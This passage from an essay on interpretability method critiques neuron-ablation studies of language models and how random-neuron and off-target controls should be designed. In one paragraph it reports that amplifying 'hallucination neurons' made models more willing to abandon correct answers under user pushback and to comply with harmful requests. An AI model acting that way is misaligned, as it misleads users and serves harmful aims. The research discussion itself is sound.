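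The position of the cells supports this. Qwen processes text from left to right, so in "Barack Obama was born in", the activation at "Obama" can't depend on "born". The cell writes the same vector whether the rest of the sentence is about his birthplace or his wife, and a later step has to select the right fact. In principle, that vector could contain all the facts, so the argument doesn't rule out storage. The experiments also covered few relations, with two PopQA questions per entity, which is thin evidence that one cell gives access to many facts.

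### Neurons for a relation

The other study, *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), groups facts by relation. It looks for neurons that help with every question about one relation, such as where a company has its headquarters. It uses the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2, from 2023, and 12 relations with more than 300 facts each.

For each relation, they gave the model prompts about that relation and four times as many about other relations. They ranked units by how well their average output separated the two groups of prompts, and kept the top 3,000. They counted units separately in each of the three MLP weight matrices, so an ordinary neuron counts twice and the coordinates of the layer's output also count. Counted this way, 3,000 units are about 0.36% of the MLP units in the 7B model.

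These units are chosen by when they are active, not by how much damage their removal causes. The selection method therefore doesn't guarantee that removing them will have a larger effect than removing random units, whereas the method used to select knowledge neurons in BERT nearly did. The experimenters also tested 50 new facts per relation, none of which shared a subject with the facts used to find that relation's units.

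Zeroing the 3,000 units lowered accuracy on these new facts for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random units, averaged over ten draws, made little difference. Some relations were much more sensitive than others. Zeroing just 50 units cut accuracy on stars' constellations from 80% to 50%, but zeroing 50,000 still left accuracy on people's occupations at about 20%.

With 3,000 units off, accuracy in English fell to zero on only one relation, the country a landmark is in, and only in the 13B model. The model could still answer some of those questions in German. It therefore still had at least some of the facts without the units, which had been helping it to reach them in English.

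#### What happened to the other relations

Average accuracy on the other 11 relations stayed roughly stable until the experimenters had zeroed 3,000 to 10,000 units. When they zeroed 50,000 headquarters units, accuracy on every relation approached zero, which looks like general damage.

Some relations departed sharply from the average. Zeroing the units for which sport an athlete plays also greatly impaired answers about the athlete's playing position, but not the other way round. Zeroing the units for people's fathers impaired answers about their mothers too, and in the 7B model the two sets shared 2,053 of their 3,000 units. Less obviously, zeroing the constellation units affected answers about which continent a landmark is on, perhaps because both relations concern location.

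Zeroing one relation's neurons sometimes improved accuracy on another relation. In the 7B model, accuracy on people's mothers rose when the experimenters zeroed the neurons for any of five other relations. Liu and colleagues suggest that those neurons normally interfere. They may be right, but they measured changes as a share of the original accuracy on only 50 questions. If the model originally got 10 right, one more correct answer counts as a 10% improvement.

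They also checked whether the units act together. They found 103 questions that the 7B model got right with 1,000 units off and wrong with 3,000 off. When they zeroed only the additional 2,000, the model failed on 25 of these. The other 78 failures required zeroing both groups, so the additional 2,000 can't be credited with storing those facts.

Results also depend on how broadly a relation is defined. In *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Hirlimann, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) found no strong set of neurons for the relation between a product and the company that makes it, but ablation worked much better when they narrowed the relation to cars. The broad relation seems to have combined several things that the model handles differently. They also found that the choice of signal for ranking neurons affects the result, and that the overlap between relations is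 not due only to shared subjects.

### What an off-target control can rule out

If ablating neurons stops the model from answering questions about Obama but not comparable questions about Trump, general damage is a poor explanation. This off-target control is much better at ruling out general damage than a comparison with random neurons, because ablating keystone neurons would also hurt answers about Obama far more than ablating random neurons would.

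Using other facts as the control does not correct for how the experimenter chose the neurons. A search through half a million neurons for one that affects answers about Obama but not Trump may succeed even if the model has no dedicated Obama neuron, because individual neurons will differ in which names they affect. To correct for this, the experimenter can test the chosen neurons on questions and controls not used in the search. The activation test partly does this for entity cells, and the new facts partly do it for relation neurons.

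The control also fails if the other facts are harder to lose than the target. Suppose an ablation lowers the right answer's logit by 2 on every question. If the right answer led the runner-up by 1 for the target fact and by 5 for the others, the model will get only the target wrong. Counting right answers would then make the effect look highly specific, even though the ablation lowered every right answer's logit equally.

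Rare facts are probably more fragile under ablation. Liu and colleagues counted how many documents in a large open text collection mentioned both the subject and the answer of each fact. Facts that survived ablation were more common than those that didn't in 9 of 12 relations in the 7B model and 9 of 11 in the 13B model. The difference was statistically significant only in the larger model (p = 0.03, against 0.11), and the collection was a stand-in for Llama-2's undisclosed training data. Still, testing an obscure fact against famous controls risks a false positive, because the obscure fact may be lost only because it is rarer.

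Even random damage can seem to impair one ability in particular. When Ji and colleagues zeroed 14,272 random units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its MATH500 score fell by a much larger proportion than its MMLU score. If someone had proposed that those units were mathematics neurons and used MMLU as the off-target control, the result would have seemed to confirm the proposal.

The off-target facts should therefore start with about the same probability as the target and about the same margin over the second most likely answer, and they should be about as common in ordinary text. Ablating random neurons first also helps, to check that the model's recall of both sets of facts deteriorates at a similar rate.

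A more demanding test works in both directions. The experimenter reverses Obama's cell and Trump's cell separately, and asks the model about both men each time. If Obama's facts were easier to disrupt, they would suffer more in both cases. If reversing each cell mainly harms recall about its own entity, that difference can't explain the result. The athletes' sports and playing positions fail this test, since only one of the two sets of units did much harm to the other relation.

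## Neuron sets that beat random neurons but are not the only ones

Ablating a chosen set of neurons may do far more damage than ablating random ones, and spare other facts, even when many other sets would give the same result. Random draws sometimes turn up these other sets. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a particle-physics classifier with 16 attention heads. With only six chosen heads left on, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.953 (the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing). Random sets of six averaged 0.869, but 8 of the 200 random sets did at least as well as the chosen one. At that rate, about 320 of the 8,008 possible sets would match or beat it.

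A few random draws from thousands of neurons are very unlikely to produce an alternative set, so experimenters have to search for one deliberately.

### Hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *H-Neurons* that fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons can predict when it will hallucinate, or give a fluent but false answer. They asked each model trivia questions ten times each, and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each answer, they measured the size of every neuron's contribution hⱼvⱼ relative to the layer's output. Using a method called sparse probing, they then trained a classifier to recognise wrong answers from a weighted sum of these measurements, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. The neurons with positive weights are the "hallucination neurons".

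On new trivia questions, these classifiers were right 70% to 84% of the time in six models, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. Gao and colleagues describe this advantage as consistent across all models and tests, but on questions about made-up things, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B was 43.1% accurate with hallucination neurons and 50.6% accurate with random neurons.

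This control concerns prediction. To test how the neurons affect behavior, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors between 0 and 3. Larger factors generally made the models more willing to accept false premises, abandon right answers when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. They report no random-neuron control for this experiment, so we can't tell how much of the change would result from amplifying any small set of neurons.

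In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (September 2026) re-examined the claim on Google's Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. Their probes kept between two and nine of each model's 348,160 neurons. For the ablation, they used the nine from Gemma's probe on general knowledge and the seven from MedGemma's probe on biomedicine. They multiplied these neurons' outgoing weights by 0 or 2 and tested the models on 500 questions with five random seeds. (Elsewhere they describe scaling the activations, which would give the same outputs.) As a control, they drew the same number of random neurons from each layer.

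| Model and questions | Intact | Chosen neurons × 0 | Chosen neurons × 2 | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, general knowledge | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma, biomedicine | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues conclude that suppressing the chosen neurons has a significant effect that suppressing random neurons does not reproduce. But their significance test compares the suppressed model with the intact one, so it can't support the claim about random neurons. Gemma answered about 12 fewer of 500 questions correctly with the chosen neurons suppressed and about 7 fewer with random neurons suppressed, which is a small margin. In MedGemma, the margin exists only because suppressing random neurons happened to raise accuracy, by twice as much as suppressing the chosen neurons changed it.

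It is also odd that both suppressing and doubling hallucination neurons made the models less accurate. The selection rule may explain some of this. Gao and colleagues kept only neurons with positive weights, which are more active in wrong answers. Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, so their sets may include neurons that are more active in right answers. They also measured only accuracy, so their experiment doesn't test whether the original neurons make models more compliant.

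#### Stand-ins for larger groups

A known weakness of sparse probing is that it may select one neuron arbitrarily from a correlated group. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 on them. The usual sparse penalty, L1, adds up the sizes of the weights. It is 2 for both (2, 0) and (1, 1), so a tiny difference in the training data can determine which neuron is kept. An L2 penalty adds up the squares, giving 4 for (2, 0) and 2 for (1, 1), so it favours sharing the weight.

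Cavus and colleagues checked for this in Gemma. Of the 22 neurons selected with a probe across three question sets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. This result is hard to interpret because they don't report how many random neurons would meet the same standard. With 348,160 neurons to compare against, perhaps most would.

The instability of the selection is better evidence. Refitting the probe to resampled data produced sets with an average pairwise overlap of 0.45 to 0.69, measured as the neurons in both sets divided by the neurons in either. Switching to an L2 penalty left at most a quarter of the chosen neurons among the top-ranked ones.

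The chosen neurons also varied with the subject. The sets for general knowledge and biomedicine shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance, but the biomedical set shared none with the set for questions people typed into a search engine. Yet a probe trained on those search questions reached an AUROC of 0.809 on the biomedical questions. The signal that separates right from wrong answers can evidently be read from more than one set of neurons.

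*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) found much weaker transfer. Across five models and six kinds of task, probes had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the task they were trained for and 0.563 on the others. But the tasks included judging the tone of financial news and spotting security flaws in code, and any wrong answer counted as a hallucination. A probe trained on trivia could fail on these tasks because the mistakes are different. Even on a single task, the neuron sets found by retraining with a new random seed had an average overlap of 0.467, or about 64% of neurons shared between two sets of equal size.

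### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

The company Goodfire asked Qwen3-32B a riddle whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. When it removed a group of 18 neurons, the probability of "Scar" was 0.24 and the model answered "Simba". When it removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability was 0.91. Yavuz (November 2026) started from this example in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* and asked how many neurons such a group needs and whether other neurons would do as well. Yavuz used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, because it is possible to test all 4,096 subsets of a group that size.

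#### The same neurons for every capital

Yavuz tested Qwen3-0.6B on ten questions about capitals, each with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons, mainly by how much damage zeroing them at the last token did, and measured how far the right option's logit exceeded the wrong one's. Zeroing these neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers left it almost unchanged. Yavuz also used highly active neurons as a control, but chose ones with a low estimated effect, which makes the comparison lenient.

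The chosen neurons' effects carried over to reworded questions, and zeroing these neurons lowered the margin on ten new questions by 24%. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. The activations had a median size of 2.53 and typically differed by only 0.12 between questions. One neuron had the strongest effect for all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the order of the options.

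So zeroing these neurons removed a nearly constant contribution that later layers rely on, like that of the imaginary neuron whose activation always stays between 4.8 and 5.2. There is no sign that it removed any information about Paris. The neurons may still help the model to name capitals in general or to choose between two options. The effect also transferred to new questions, which suggests that the neurons had little to do with any particular question.

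#### From Scar to Simba

In the other study, Yavuz gave three models two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba before it can name Scar. Yavuz replaced the activations of selected neurons with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", rather than zeroing them. The answer counts as flipped if "Simba" then has a higher logit than "Scar". Yavuz chose a separate group of 12 neurons for each question and drew one random group to match it layer by layer.

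| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the 12 chosen neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewest neurons needed for a flip | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Questions with two separate sets that each flip the answer | 3 | 7 | 7 |

Random neurons never flipped an answer, so these results are excellent by the usual standard. But flipping an answer never required all 12 chosen neurons. For 17 of the 28 questions whose answers flipped, Yavuz found two non-overlapping sets of neurons that could each flip the answer. All of these sets came from the 12 chosen neurons, so there may be many more elsewhere in the model.

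Whether a set looks unique depends heavily on how confident the model was. Suppose ablating each of 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, ablating any five of them flips the answer, which gives 792 sets of five, many pairs of which share no neurons. If the lead is 4, a flip takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine share at least six, even though each neuron has the same effect as before. Yavuz's results show the same pattern. Yavuz found separate sets for 13 of the 15 questions with a lead below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. However, Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results.

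Rounding could also affect the counts. The models ran at low numerical precision, so Yavuz measured some subsets again under slightly different conditions and found discrepancies of up to 0.125 to 0.5 logits, depending on the model. Yavuz allowed for this noise when looking for interactions between neurons but not when counting flips. Some questions may have had a lead of little more than 1 logit, so rounding may explain the flips for a few of the smallest sets. Yavuz also didn't check the separate sets by letting the model write out its answer.

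The groups transferred well to rewordings. Across all subsets, the ones with the largest effects on one wording also had the largest effects on another, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. On other two-step questions, the same neurons typically lowered the lead by only 9% to 18%, compared with 152% to 189% on their own question. These groups are therefore tied to their questions, unlike the capital neurons. But copying in activations from an *unrelated* two-step question also lowered the lead by 85% to 92%. A good part of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the original answer, which can happen whether or not the neurons carry "Simba".

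### Learning which weights to remove

Yavuz measured neurons and then tested combinations of the strongest. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) instead trained a program to find a combination whose removal deletes chosen facts and spares everything else. They used GPT-2 models and small groups of facts such as "A chart is a map".

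Their method gives each weight i in the upper half of the model an adjustable number lᵢ, which determines how likely the program is to remove that weight. At each training step, the program draws a mask, a list of which weights to set to zero, and runs the model without them. It then adjusts the numbers lᵢ to reduce

loss = λ₁·S + λ₂·F + λ₃·T + λ₄·N

S measures how far the model is from giving every possible answer to the chosen facts the same probability. F measures how far its predictions on other facts have moved from the intact model's, and T measures the same for ordinary text. N is the average removal probability, and including it keeps the mask small. The λs set the relative importance of the four terms. Training only selects which weights to mask and never changes the model's own weights, so the result is a form of weight nullification.

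Bayazit and colleagues also learned masks over neurons, where a single switch controls all the weights in a matrix that read from the same unit. Units in the attention layers count as neurons here too. For comparison, they removed random weights or neurons, in the same proportion from each matrix as the learned mask. The table shows the changes in perplexity for GPT-2 small, averaged over seven groups of 11 to 19 facts.

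| Removed | Share removed | Chosen facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting perplexity) | 0% | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| Learned weights | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Learned neurons | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The learned weight masks suppressed the chosen facts much better than random masks did, and barely changed how the model handled other facts and ordinary text. They also worked on 20 other wordings of the facts. The neuron masks suppressed the chosen facts at least as well, but harmed the model's recall of other facts more than masking random neurons did. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that neurons serve too many purposes for a mask to separate one group of facts from the rest. The search also has far more options with weights, since the upper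 half of GPT-2 small has about 42 million weights but only about 32,000 units that a neuron mask can switch off.

The 1.4% mask covers about 600,000 weights for at most 19 facts. It spares other facts because of how it was trained. In a test without the term F, perplexity on other facts rose by about 1,700. The researchers measured the final damage on facts held out of training, but they excluded every statement that shared a word with a target group, so the test left out the facts most likely to be damaged, those about the same things.

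### How a search can delete a fact that is everywhere

Suppose that, for one fact, the right answer's lead over the runner-up comes from 10,000 neurons. Of these, 5,250 each raise the lead by 0.01 and 4,750 each lower it by 0.01, so the lead is 52.5 − 47.5 = 5. Every neuron matters equally, so the fact is spread as widely as possible. Suppose a second fact also has a lead of 5 for the same reason, but an unrelated selection of neurons raises it.

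About 2,750 neurons then raise the leads of both facts, and about 2,500 raise the first fact's lead and lower the second's. A search can pick 250 of each kind to remove. The first fact's lead then falls by 500 × 0.01 = 5, to zero. The second fact's lead loses 2.5 and gains 2.5, so it does not change. Removing 500 random neurons would lower each lead by only about 0.25 on average.

These 500 neurons would easily pass a random-neuron control and an off-target control. They would pass the off-target control even on new facts, because the search never used those facts and removing these neurons would affect them no more than removing random ones. But the first fact was not stored specifically in those 500 neurons, and the search could have found nine such sets with no neuron in common.

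Real models are less tidy, but the argument requires only that contributions roughly add up and that there are many subsets to choose from. Yavuz's neurons were close to additive, and 12 neurons have 4,096 subsets, while 300 have more than 10⁹⁰. With so many subsets, some are bound to have nearly the same total effect despite having few neurons in common, and the model's answer is the same as long as the difference in effect is smaller than that answer's lead over the alternatives. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026; not the group that studied degenerate knowledge neurons) proves a general version of this argument under similar assumptions.

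### What repeated searches show

If a fact is stored in one place, searches that start from different random seeds should keep finding the same weights. If it is spread out, each search may find a different set, and every set will appear to store the fact.

Bayazit and colleagues ran their search three times for the same facts. Only 3% to 4% of the weights that at least one run selected were in all three masks. This overlap is still far above chance. For one group of facts, the three masks shared about 34,000 weights, while random masks of that size would share a few dozen. But masks for three different groups of facts, found with the same seed, overlapped just as much, so the shared weights probably do something that matters for all these statements.

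Neuron masks from different seeds overlapped by 34% to 44%. This could mean that the neurons are more specific to the facts, but Bayazit and colleagues don't report how much the neuron masks for different facts overlap, which would help to show whether they are.

They also removed only the weights that all three runs had selected. If the model stored the facts in those weights, removing them should have been enough to erase the facts. Perplexity on the chosen facts rose by only 7.9, compared with 379 for a typical single mask. Removing every weight that *any* of the runs had selected raised it by 1,984, but also began to damage other facts. Removing the neurons shared by all three runs had more effect than removing the shared weights, raising perplexity by 64, compared with 396 for a single neuron mask.

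This second test matters because a small overlap can be misleading. Chen and colleagues searched 20 times for sets of connections between GPT-2's attention heads and MLP layers that could complete sentences like the one about Mary and John with everything else switched off. The sets had roughly 1,000 connections each and got an average of 99.95% of the sentences right. Only 20 of the 6,560 connections that appeared in any set were in all of them. When they added a penalty for reusing connections, this fell to 11 of 7,382.

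Although the sets have almost nothing in common by that count, the model got more than 90% of the sentences right with only those 11 connections, and 86.7% with only three of them. Removing any one of the three from the whole model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. Chen and colleagues stress that no single connection is necessary, and that they found working sets without any of the three when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks. Even so, most of their 20 solutions seem to share a small core that accounts for much of the accuracy. An experimenter who repeats a search should therefore measure what the shared part does, as well as how large it is.

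Another check is to run the search where it should fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends trying the same method on a network with random weights, because many methods find plausible explanations even there. A random network has no facts to delete, so for learned masks it would make more sense to keep the trained model and search for a mask that deletes a set of unrelated facts. If the search deletes unrelated facts as cleanly as related ones, its success with the related facts is not evidence that the model stores them together.

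## How to draw the random neurons, and how many times

Most random-neuron controls so far have matched the target neurons only in number. Ablating the target neurons can easily have a larger effect than these controls, because random neurons usually contribute much less to the model than selected ones, so ablating them removes less. A stronger control removes about as much as the target ablation, from a similar part of the model. The experimenter also needs enough random sets to see how much their effects vary.

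### Most random neurons remove almost nothing

Zeroing neuron j takes the vector hⱼvⱼ out of the layer's output. The length of that vector is

‖hⱼvⱼ‖ = |hⱼ| × ‖vⱼ‖

where ‖vⱼ‖ is the length of the neuron's outgoing weight vector. If the activation is 3 and the outgoing weights have length 2, zeroing the neuron removes a vector of length 6. If the activation is only 0.05, it removes a vector of length 0.1, one sixtieth as much.

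Neurons are often inactive or nearly so. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) examines models with gated MLP layers, where the activation is f(x·kⱼ) multiplied by x·gⱼ. Over all neurons and seven languages, f(x·kⱼ) was positive only about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time it was close to zero or slightly negative, because f in these models never goes below about −0.28. A neuron that is inactive on a prompt can't affect the answer, so any method that selects neurons for their effect will select active ones. Comparing them with random neurons therefore partly measures the difference between active and inactive neurons.

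Replacing the activation with its mean mⱼ instead of zero changes the stream by |hⱼ − mⱼ| × ‖vⱼ‖. The table compares three neurons whose outgoing weight vectors each have length 2.

| Neuron | Activation on the prompt | Mean activation | Change from zeroing | Change from mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active on this prompt | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 5 |
| Quiet | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Always on | 5.2 | 5 | 10.4 | 0.4 |

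The always-on neuron would be a tough control for the active one under zero ablation but a very weak one under mean ablation. The experimenter therefore has to match the controls for the type of ablation used and at the token positions where it is applied, since a neuron with low average activation may be highly active at "Ireland".

The amount removed by ablating a set of neurons also depends on the directions of the vectors they contribute. Suppose each of 100 neurons contributes a vector of length 1. The sum has length √100 = 10 if the vectors are all at right angles to each other, and 100 if they all point the same way. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, whereas the vectors of neurons chosen for raising the probability of "Dublin" probably point partly the same way. So the control set may remove much less in total, even if each control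 neuron's vector is exactly as long as its target's.

### What each kind of matching tests

Drawing the random units from the same layers as the targets tests whether the targets' location explains the harm. Huang needed this control because four of the five chosen attention heads in GPT-2 small were in the first two layers. Ablating random heads from those layers lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.051 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads from anywhere in the model. Location therefore had some effect, but it explains little of the 0.412 drop from ablating the chosen heads.

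Location may matter more in other models. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models on one of 15 languages and then on English as well. Zeroing the 5% of attention and MLP units most closely tied to English grammar lowered accuracy on a grammar test by up to about 3%, while zeroing random units lowered it by less than 1%, averaged over five draws.

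The random baseline changed when Issam and colleagues zeroed coordinates of each block's output instead. On ordinary test sentences, zeroing the chosen coordinates did about as much harm as zeroing random ones, so this test gave no evidence that the chosen coordinates were special. When a translation into the model's first language preceded each sentence, the units tied to grammar were mostly in the last layers. Zeroing the chosen coordinates then reduced performance by nearly 5%, and zeroing random ones also did more harm than before. Issam and colleagues suggest that damage in the last layers is worse because no later layers remain to compensate for it. If they are right, random units drawn from the whole model are too weak a control for targets near its end.

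Matching by type of weight matrix works the same way, and mattered in one of the keystone models.

#### Activation size

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated features that respond to a single word and measured how far the model's logit for that word fell. As controls for each feature, they ablated five random features of other kinds at the same token positions, choosing ones whose average activation was within a factor of two of the original feature's.

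In Gemma-2-2B, ablating single-word features did more harm than ablating their controls, even in the quarter with the lowest activations. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means the single-word feature did more harm in every pair, the results were 0.27 to 0.43 for that quarter and 0.69 to 0.83 for the quarter with the highest activations. The difference grew with activation, which is a good reason to match controls on activation, but activation size can't fully explain the difference.

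The controls barely changed the word's logit, with a median effect of −0.00006 in Gemma-2-2B. This is not very surprising, because a strongly active feature that writes in an unrelated direction will hardly affect the logit of one particular word. The experimenters measured only that logit, so the controls might well have changed the probabilities of other words.

#### The size of the vector removed

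A stricter control matches the whole vector that the ablation removes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, asked five models questions with and without letting them reason first. They then found the features active at the answer position in both cases and subtracted them from the residual stream while each model answered directly.

This lowered the probability of the answer considerably in many layers. As a control, they removed features that were active only when the model answered directly, choosing them so that the removed vector had a matching length. The probability of the answer hardly changed, so the amount removed does not explain the first drop.

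Removing an equal number of the most active features did slightly more harm than removing the shared ones. But a control set should contain few of the targets. If the most active features are mostly the shared ones, the two sets are nearly the same, and comparing them can't show whether the shared features matter only because of their large activations.

#### The shift from the usual value

The study of language neurons needed a different kind of matching, because it didn't set activations to zero. It looked for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B whose activations in one language hardly overlapped with those in others. It then replaced each neuron's activation with its average over the other languages, and measured how much the model's loss rose on text in the neuron's own language. (The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token.) This replacement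 inherently moves the neurons that distinguish languages most clearly furthest from their usual values, which is a problem when comparing them with random neurons.

The researchers drew as many random neurons from each layer as there were language neurons. They paired each random neuron with a language neuron and shifted both by the same number of their own standard deviations, between 1.6 and 2.2. Shifting the random neurons raised the loss by 0.013 on average, about 1% of the 1.198 rise from shifting the language neurons. Shifting random neurons harmed other languages as much as the target language, while shifting the language neurons left other languages almost unaffected. In SmolLM3-3B, the loss rose by 0.010 for the random neurons and 1.395 for the language neurons.

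This rules out the explanation that shifting any neuron equally far from its own normal value would do as much harm. But it doesn't equalise the change to the residual stream, because a shift of two standard deviations moves an activation by 2 if its standard deviation is 1, but only by 0.02 if its standard deviation is 0.01. Another result from the same study partly addresses this problem. When the researchers instead chose neurons by the raw distance between their activations in different languages, they got neurons that varied more, and presumably moved them further. Shifting an equal number of these neurons raised the loss by only 0.62.

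### When matching goes too far

Control neurons can match the targets so closely that they also help to produce the answer. Suppose an experimenter has found five neurons that help a model name Dublin as the capital of Ireland, and chooses controls from the same layers that are equally active on the question and have outgoing weights that point equally strongly towards "Dublin". These controls very likely help to produce the answer too. Ablating them may do just as much harm, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the original five have nothing to do with the fact.

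Cho and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. They had selected their single-word features partly because the features' vectors pointed towards the word's embedding, so they looked for controls that pointed towards it equally closely. In the layers they checked, a typical single-word feature had at most two such controls in Gemma-2-2B, which had about 16,000 features in each layer, and none in the four layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Such controls are rare because pointing towards a word's embedding is a large part of what makes a feature a single-word feature.

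They used the nearest available features instead. In one Llama layer, these did 69% as much harm as the single-word features, although they were not close matches. In Gemma, where some close matches existed, these had almost no effect. So direction seems to explain some of the harm in some layers, but the missing controls make it hard to say how much.

It is safest to match the random neurons on properties that could make ablation harmful whatever the neurons do, such as their number, layer and size. Matching on properties that the hypothesis predicts is riskier. The two kinds of property overlap, since a neuron that stores a fact would also be active when a question requires that fact. But many neurons are active on a question for other reasons, so matching on activation still leaves plenty of controls that don't store the fact, while matching on the direction of the outgoing weights may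 not.

Close matching also reduces the number of possible control sets. Five of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small can be chosen in about 481 million ways. If the controls must come from the same layers as Huang's five heads and exclude those heads, only 84 × 11 × 11 = 10,164 sets remain. That is still plenty, but if only six neurons meet the matching criteria and the target set has four, there are just 15 possible control sets.

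### How many sets to draw

Suppose the experimenter draws m random sets, and b of them do at least as much harm as the targets. The usual p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(1 + m)

The ones are there because the target set counts as one of the draws. If the targets were just another random set, each of the m + 1 sets, including the targets, would have a 1/(m + 1) probability of doing the most harm, which is also the lowest possible p-value.

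Five draws therefore can't give a p-value below 1/6, or 0.17, however much more harm the targets do than the random sets. At least 19 draws are needed to reach the conventional threshold of 0.05. With 320 draws the minimum is 1/321, or 0.003, and with Huang's 1,000 it is about 0.001.

An experiment with only a few random draws can still provide useful evidence. The study of language neurons used three draws for its displacement-matched control, so the smallest p-value it could get was 0.25. But ablating the target neurons did about 90 times as much harm as the control in one model and 140 times as much in the other. Chance is a poor explanation for that difference unless random sets occasionally do enormous harm, and three draws are too few to tell whether they do.

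#### A hundred draws

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, studied "entropy neurons", neurons in a model's last layer that affect its confidence but have little effect on which words it ranks highest. They gave models prompts with a false statement, like "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". They then fixed the entropy neurons at their mean activations and counted how often the model switched between an answer from memory, the answer in the prompt and some other answer. As a control, they did the same with 100 random sets of neurons, each the same size as the set of entropy neurons.

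They report where the entropy neurons ranked among the random sets as a percentile. The p-values below follow from the formula.

| Model | Prompts on which the answer's source changed | Percentile among 100 random sets | Approximate p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 99 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 99 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 98 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 92.5 | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 91 | 0.10 |

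Pythia and Mistral miss the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the effects are small in every model, although Tighidet and colleagues describe the finding as consistent across models. The ranking also depended on the replacement value. When they fixed the neurons at their most common value instead of the mean, Llama's percentile fell from 99 to 60.5, so about 40 of the 100 random sets did at least as well.

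#### What more draws can't fix

The p-value tests whether the target neurons behave like a random draw from the same pool. Neurons that an experimenter picked for their effect on the answer, like those in BERT, are already known not to be a random draw. Drawing a million random sets instead of a thousand would make the p-value more precise, but the comparison would still be weak.

### When a few random sets do most of the harm

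Random sets vary in how much harm they do. Of the 1,245,184 units that the keystone study counted in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 90 are keystone units. A random set of 90 units contains 90 × 90 / 1,245,184 = 0.0065 keystone units on average, so about 0.65% of such sets, or one in 154, include at least one.

Suppose that ablating a random set raises the loss by 5 if the set includes one of these keystone units, and by about 0.01 otherwise. Five draws will miss the harmful sets about 97% of the time, and the experimenter will then report that random sets raise the loss by 0.01. The true average is about 0.04, mostly because of the rare harmful sets. This example exaggerates the danger if the model fails only when it loses several keystone units together.

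The error in the spread is far worse. If the ordinary sets have a standard deviation of 0.005, a target set that raises the loss by 1 will seem about 200 standard deviations above the random average. The true standard deviation is about 0.40, which puts the target set only 2.4 standard deviations above it. Ranking the target set against the random sets is much safer, because it does more harm than all but 0.65% of them, however much harm the worst ones do.

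#### Neurons for Python

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, November 2026) found such a tail in practice. Wilam looked for neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B that respond to Python constructs such as "try" or "lambda". For each construct, Wilam selected the 5% of the model's 147,456 MLP neurons whose activations rose most when the word played its grammatical role, compared with when it appeared in a comment or a string.

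Wilam then zeroed these neurons and measured the loss at places where Python's grammar fixes the next token, which was possible for 16 parts of the language. In the model at the end of its main training, zeroing the chosen neurons raised the loss by a median of 0.40 more than zeroing the average random set, which divides the right token's probability by a further 1.5. The difference was largest for "try", at 5.95, which divides the probability by a further 380 or so.

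The chosen neurons did more harm than the average random set in 14 of the 16 cases, but more harm than all 320 random sets in only 8. Those same 8 cases remained significant after correcting for the 16 tests. Earlier in training, after 4.19 billion tokens, the chosen neurons did more harm than every random set in only 2 cases. Comparing them only with the random average would have given a much more favourable result.

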